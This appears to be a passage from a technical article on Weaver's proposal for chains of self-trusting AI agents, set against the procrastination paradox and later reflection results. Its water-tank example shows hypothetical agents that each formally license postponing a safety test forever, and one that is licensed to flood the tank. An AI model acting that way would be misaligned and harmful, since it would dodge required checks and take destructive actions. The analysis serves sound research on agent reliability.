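5. start → □[κ₁]G, because κ₁ is κ₂ + 1.

M₂ can license M₃ in the same way, and so on without end.

Line 5 depends on a step that Weaver leaves implicit. In line 4, κ₂ is a symbol inside a boxed sentence, while in line 5 its value determines how many boxes there are. Capture connects the two, because if κ₂ = x, then it is assertible that κ₂ = x. Ordinary provability does not connect them, since T* does not prove κ₂ = x for any number x. This derivation therefore does not work with Prov, unlike the countdown from nine.

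Weaver argues that the criteria are effectively equivalent, even though they seem to become stricter from one agent to the next, as in the finite chain. His reason is that the constants have no definite values. He told Muehlhauser that replacing κ with κ + 1 turns each agent into its predecessor without changing what the agent can prove. Informally, he pictures κ₁ as some very large number that nobody specifies.

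The criteria also do not accommodate the box rule. An agent that followed the rule would accept takes(b) → □[κ₂]G with any number of further boxes in front, and its parent would again have no definite number of boxes. Weaver mentions that transfinite degrees of assertibility, with κᵢ · ω boxes, could accommodate the rule, but does not develop the idea.

### A valve test that no one runs

Ordinary numbers cannot satisfy all the new axioms. If κ₁ were 1,000, then κ₁₀₀₁ would be 0 and κ₁₀₀₂ would have to be negative. T* is still consistent if T is, because any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the axioms. Suitable ordinary numbers, such as 1,000, 999, 998 and so on, can satisfy any finite number of them. But every model of T* is nonstandard, meaning it contains infinite "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones.

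The proof of Theorem 3.2 assumes that the axioms of the base theory are true of the ordinary numbers, but at least one axiom of T* is false whatever values the constants take. Weaver assumes, without proving it, that versions of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 hold for T*□. No published test of this assumption seems to exist, so the next two arguments apply his axioms directly to the tank.

Let the goal G be that some agent in the chain runs the valve test. Each agent can either run the test or start the next agent. Its program first searches for a licence to start the next agent, with enough time to find the derivation above. If the program finds none, the agent runs the test.

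M₁ can prove both premises about M₂. The program guarantees that M₂ either starts M₃ or runs the test. M₂ also has a proof for whichever it does, because it starts M₃ only with a licence, and running the test achieves G, from which capture and induction give □[κ₂]G. So M₁ finds its licence and starts M₂. M₂ does the same with M₃, and so does every later agent. All of them follow their criteria, but none of them ever runs the test.

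The same program succeeds in the countdown from nine. If no earlier controller has run the test, C₀ has no licence to pass the task on, so it runs the test itself.

The guarantee from Theorem 3.2 fails here. M₁ actually starts M₂, so T*□ proves □[κ₁]G although G is false. In Weaver's construction, a false sentence with nine boxes counts as false at stage 9, but there is no stage κ₁.

### The endless chain licenses everything

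One might answer that real tasks have deadlines. If someone has to run the test by step 1,000, the agent in charge at that step cannot postpone it any longer. But Weaver's construction has a worse problem, which does not depend on an infinite future. T*□ proves each of the following:

1. For every n, Prov(κ₁ ≥ n). The first n of the new axioms give κ₁ = κₙ₊₁ + n.
2. For every n, □(κ₁ ≥ n), from 1 by assertible soundness.
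3. □(for every n, κ₁ ≥ n), from 2 by the axiom for "every".
4. □(0 = 1), from 3, because a number at least as large as every number would be at least as large as itself plus 1.

So if Theorem 3.1 holds for T*□, as the derivation of M₁'s licence requires, then Theorem 3.2 fails for it, and a false sentence is provably assertible with a single box.

Every other sentence is then assertible too, including G with κ₁ − 1 boxes in front, so □[κ₁]G is a theorem. An implication is provable if its consequent is, so takes(b) → □[κ₁]G is a theorem for every action b. M₁ is therefore licensed to start M₂, but also to open the inlet fully and flood the tank. If it considers the inlet command first, it can send it immediately, and no deadline prevents this.

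Giving up the axiom for "every" would not repair the system. Line 2 covers the case where n is κ₁ + 1, and capture makes the value of κ₁ assertible. These two facts make 0 = 1 assertible without that axiom. Line 5 of M₁'s licence also depends on capture, so giving up capture would remove both the contradiction in the box and the licence.

Keeping only the first million of the new axioms restores the guarantee, because ordinary numbers can satisfy them and the proof of Theorem 3.2 works again. But the chain then has at most a million handovers, like a countdown whose starting number the designer left open.

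### What any endless chain must give up

In his paper, Weaver observed that the two endless chains of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had a "nonstandard flavor" and guessed that this was unavoidable. By the time he spoke to Muehlhauser in 2014, Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong had a theorem that made the guess precise. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) states that if every theory in an infinite series contains PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. So none of the theories can be true of the ordinary numbers.

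In *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Fallenstein (2013) derives this from the procrastination paradox, with a separate theory Tₙ for each controller n. Because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, every controller finds a proof that a later controller will run the valve test, and so it waits. No controller runs the test, so every Tₙ proves a false statement.

A reader of the post noted that the proof assumes the sequence of theories is definable in arithmetic, and Fallenstein agreed. Any sequence a program can generate meets this condition. The theorem as stated does not apply to Weaver's agents, who share one theory and claim only assertibility, but they postpone the test for the same reason.

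The theorem rules out endless chains only when each theory proves the full soundness of the next. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, shows how to build the chain that works for Π1 goals. Let Tₙ be PA plus one axiom:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, Tₙ can check the number n and conclude that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The proof that T₀ is consistent begins inside ZFC, with the assumption that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a first number n that codes a contradiction, so the extra axiom of Tₙ has no effect and Tₙ is just PA. The theory before it is PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on for n steps back to T₀. ZFC proves all these theories consistent, so it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could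 verify this by a finite check and would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids if ZFC is consistent.

This chain is like a countdown that would end at the first contradiction in ZFC. Presumably ZFC has no contradiction, so the countdown never ends, but PA cannot prove that. Each theory proves slightly less than the one before, though Fallenstein notes that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength.

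Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, set out which endless chains a program can generate. A Σ2 sentence has the form "for some x, for every y, P(x, y)", where P can be checked. The tank goals in this table are added for comparison:

| What each theory proves about the next | Tank goals covered | Is there an endless chain? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | The tank never overflows | Yes, with sound theories |
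| It proves no false Σ1 sentence | Also the valve test | Yes, with theories that prove no false Σ1 sentence |
| It proves no false Σ2 sentence | Also "from some step on, the level stays at or below 100" | Not with theories that prove no false Σ2 sentence |
| Uniform reflection, for each formula | All of these | Yes, but the known theories prove false Σ1 sentences |

Łełyk and Walsh credit the first row to Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, the next two to Pakhomov and Walsh, and the last to Visser. Visser's chain uses much the same trick with contradictions in set theory. The second row goes further than the ascending sequence that Fallenstein and Soares reported, which did not cover the valve test. However, the second row's theories extend only a fragment of PA, so they need not contain all of it.

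Such a chain can handle the valve test without postponing it forever. Suppose each controller searches for a limited time for a proof that a later one runs the test, and runs the test itself if it finds none. "Some controller runs the test" is then a Σ1 sentence. If the first controller waits, it has found a proof that a later one runs the test. Its theory proves no false Σ1 sentence, so a later controller does run the test, having failed to find its own proof in time. In Fallenstein's argument, the controllers search without a limit. Whether one of them runs the test then depends on whether a proof exists at all, so the sentence is Σ2, and the chain in the second row gives no reflection for it.

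According to Łełyk and Walsh, endless chains of consistency proofs have a further restriction: there is no such chain for which PA can prove, in a single statement, that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent. Weaver's system T*□ has a similar difficulty, because it can prove in a single statement that its list of constants never ends, and the derivation of □(0 = 1) starts from that statement.

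### Weaver's verdict and what came later

In 2014, Weaver told Muehlhauser that the description of the problem was missing something essential and that people should look at ways of changing it. He did not argue for pursuing the κ construction. Of the available approaches, he preferred Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, in which agents prove their claims for an unspecified number that drops by one with each successor.

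*Results from MIRI's December workshop* reports that one version of that approach loses mathematical strength when an agent rewrites itself, though the participants had hoped it would not. They also combined parametric polymorphism with the chain for Π1 goals to handle goals that are not Π1, and called the result "Fallenstein's monster" because it looked so patched together.

No later paper seems to examine the κ construction. The procrastination problem has received further study, because it also arises when agents use probabilities instead of proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. For every agent in an endless series, the oracle can give probability 1 to the claim that this agent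 or a later one presses a button, even though none of them ever does. These answers are consistent because each claim depends on the next and nothing settles any of them.

One commenter under the post points out that the problem disappears if the succession of agents has to end, for example because the universe is finite. Another finds it hard to take errors about infinite situations seriously, since many methods of reasoning fail there. A possible remedy is to give later results less weight, so that an agent loses something by waiting. In *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, Fallenstein answers such doubts by arguing that PA and ZFC can describe infinite worlds. A faulty argument about such a world can therefore become a formal proof of a contradiction, which an agent in a finite world could also find.

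More recent work on trust between agents uses logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time. *What comes with cheap math* describes a project to model how one such inductor could trust another. The author had an AI system write the proofs and check them in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, but had not yet read the proofs or even the theorem statements. A successful check shows that a theorem follows from its formal definitions, but someone still has to read the statement to tell whether the theorem is about trust.
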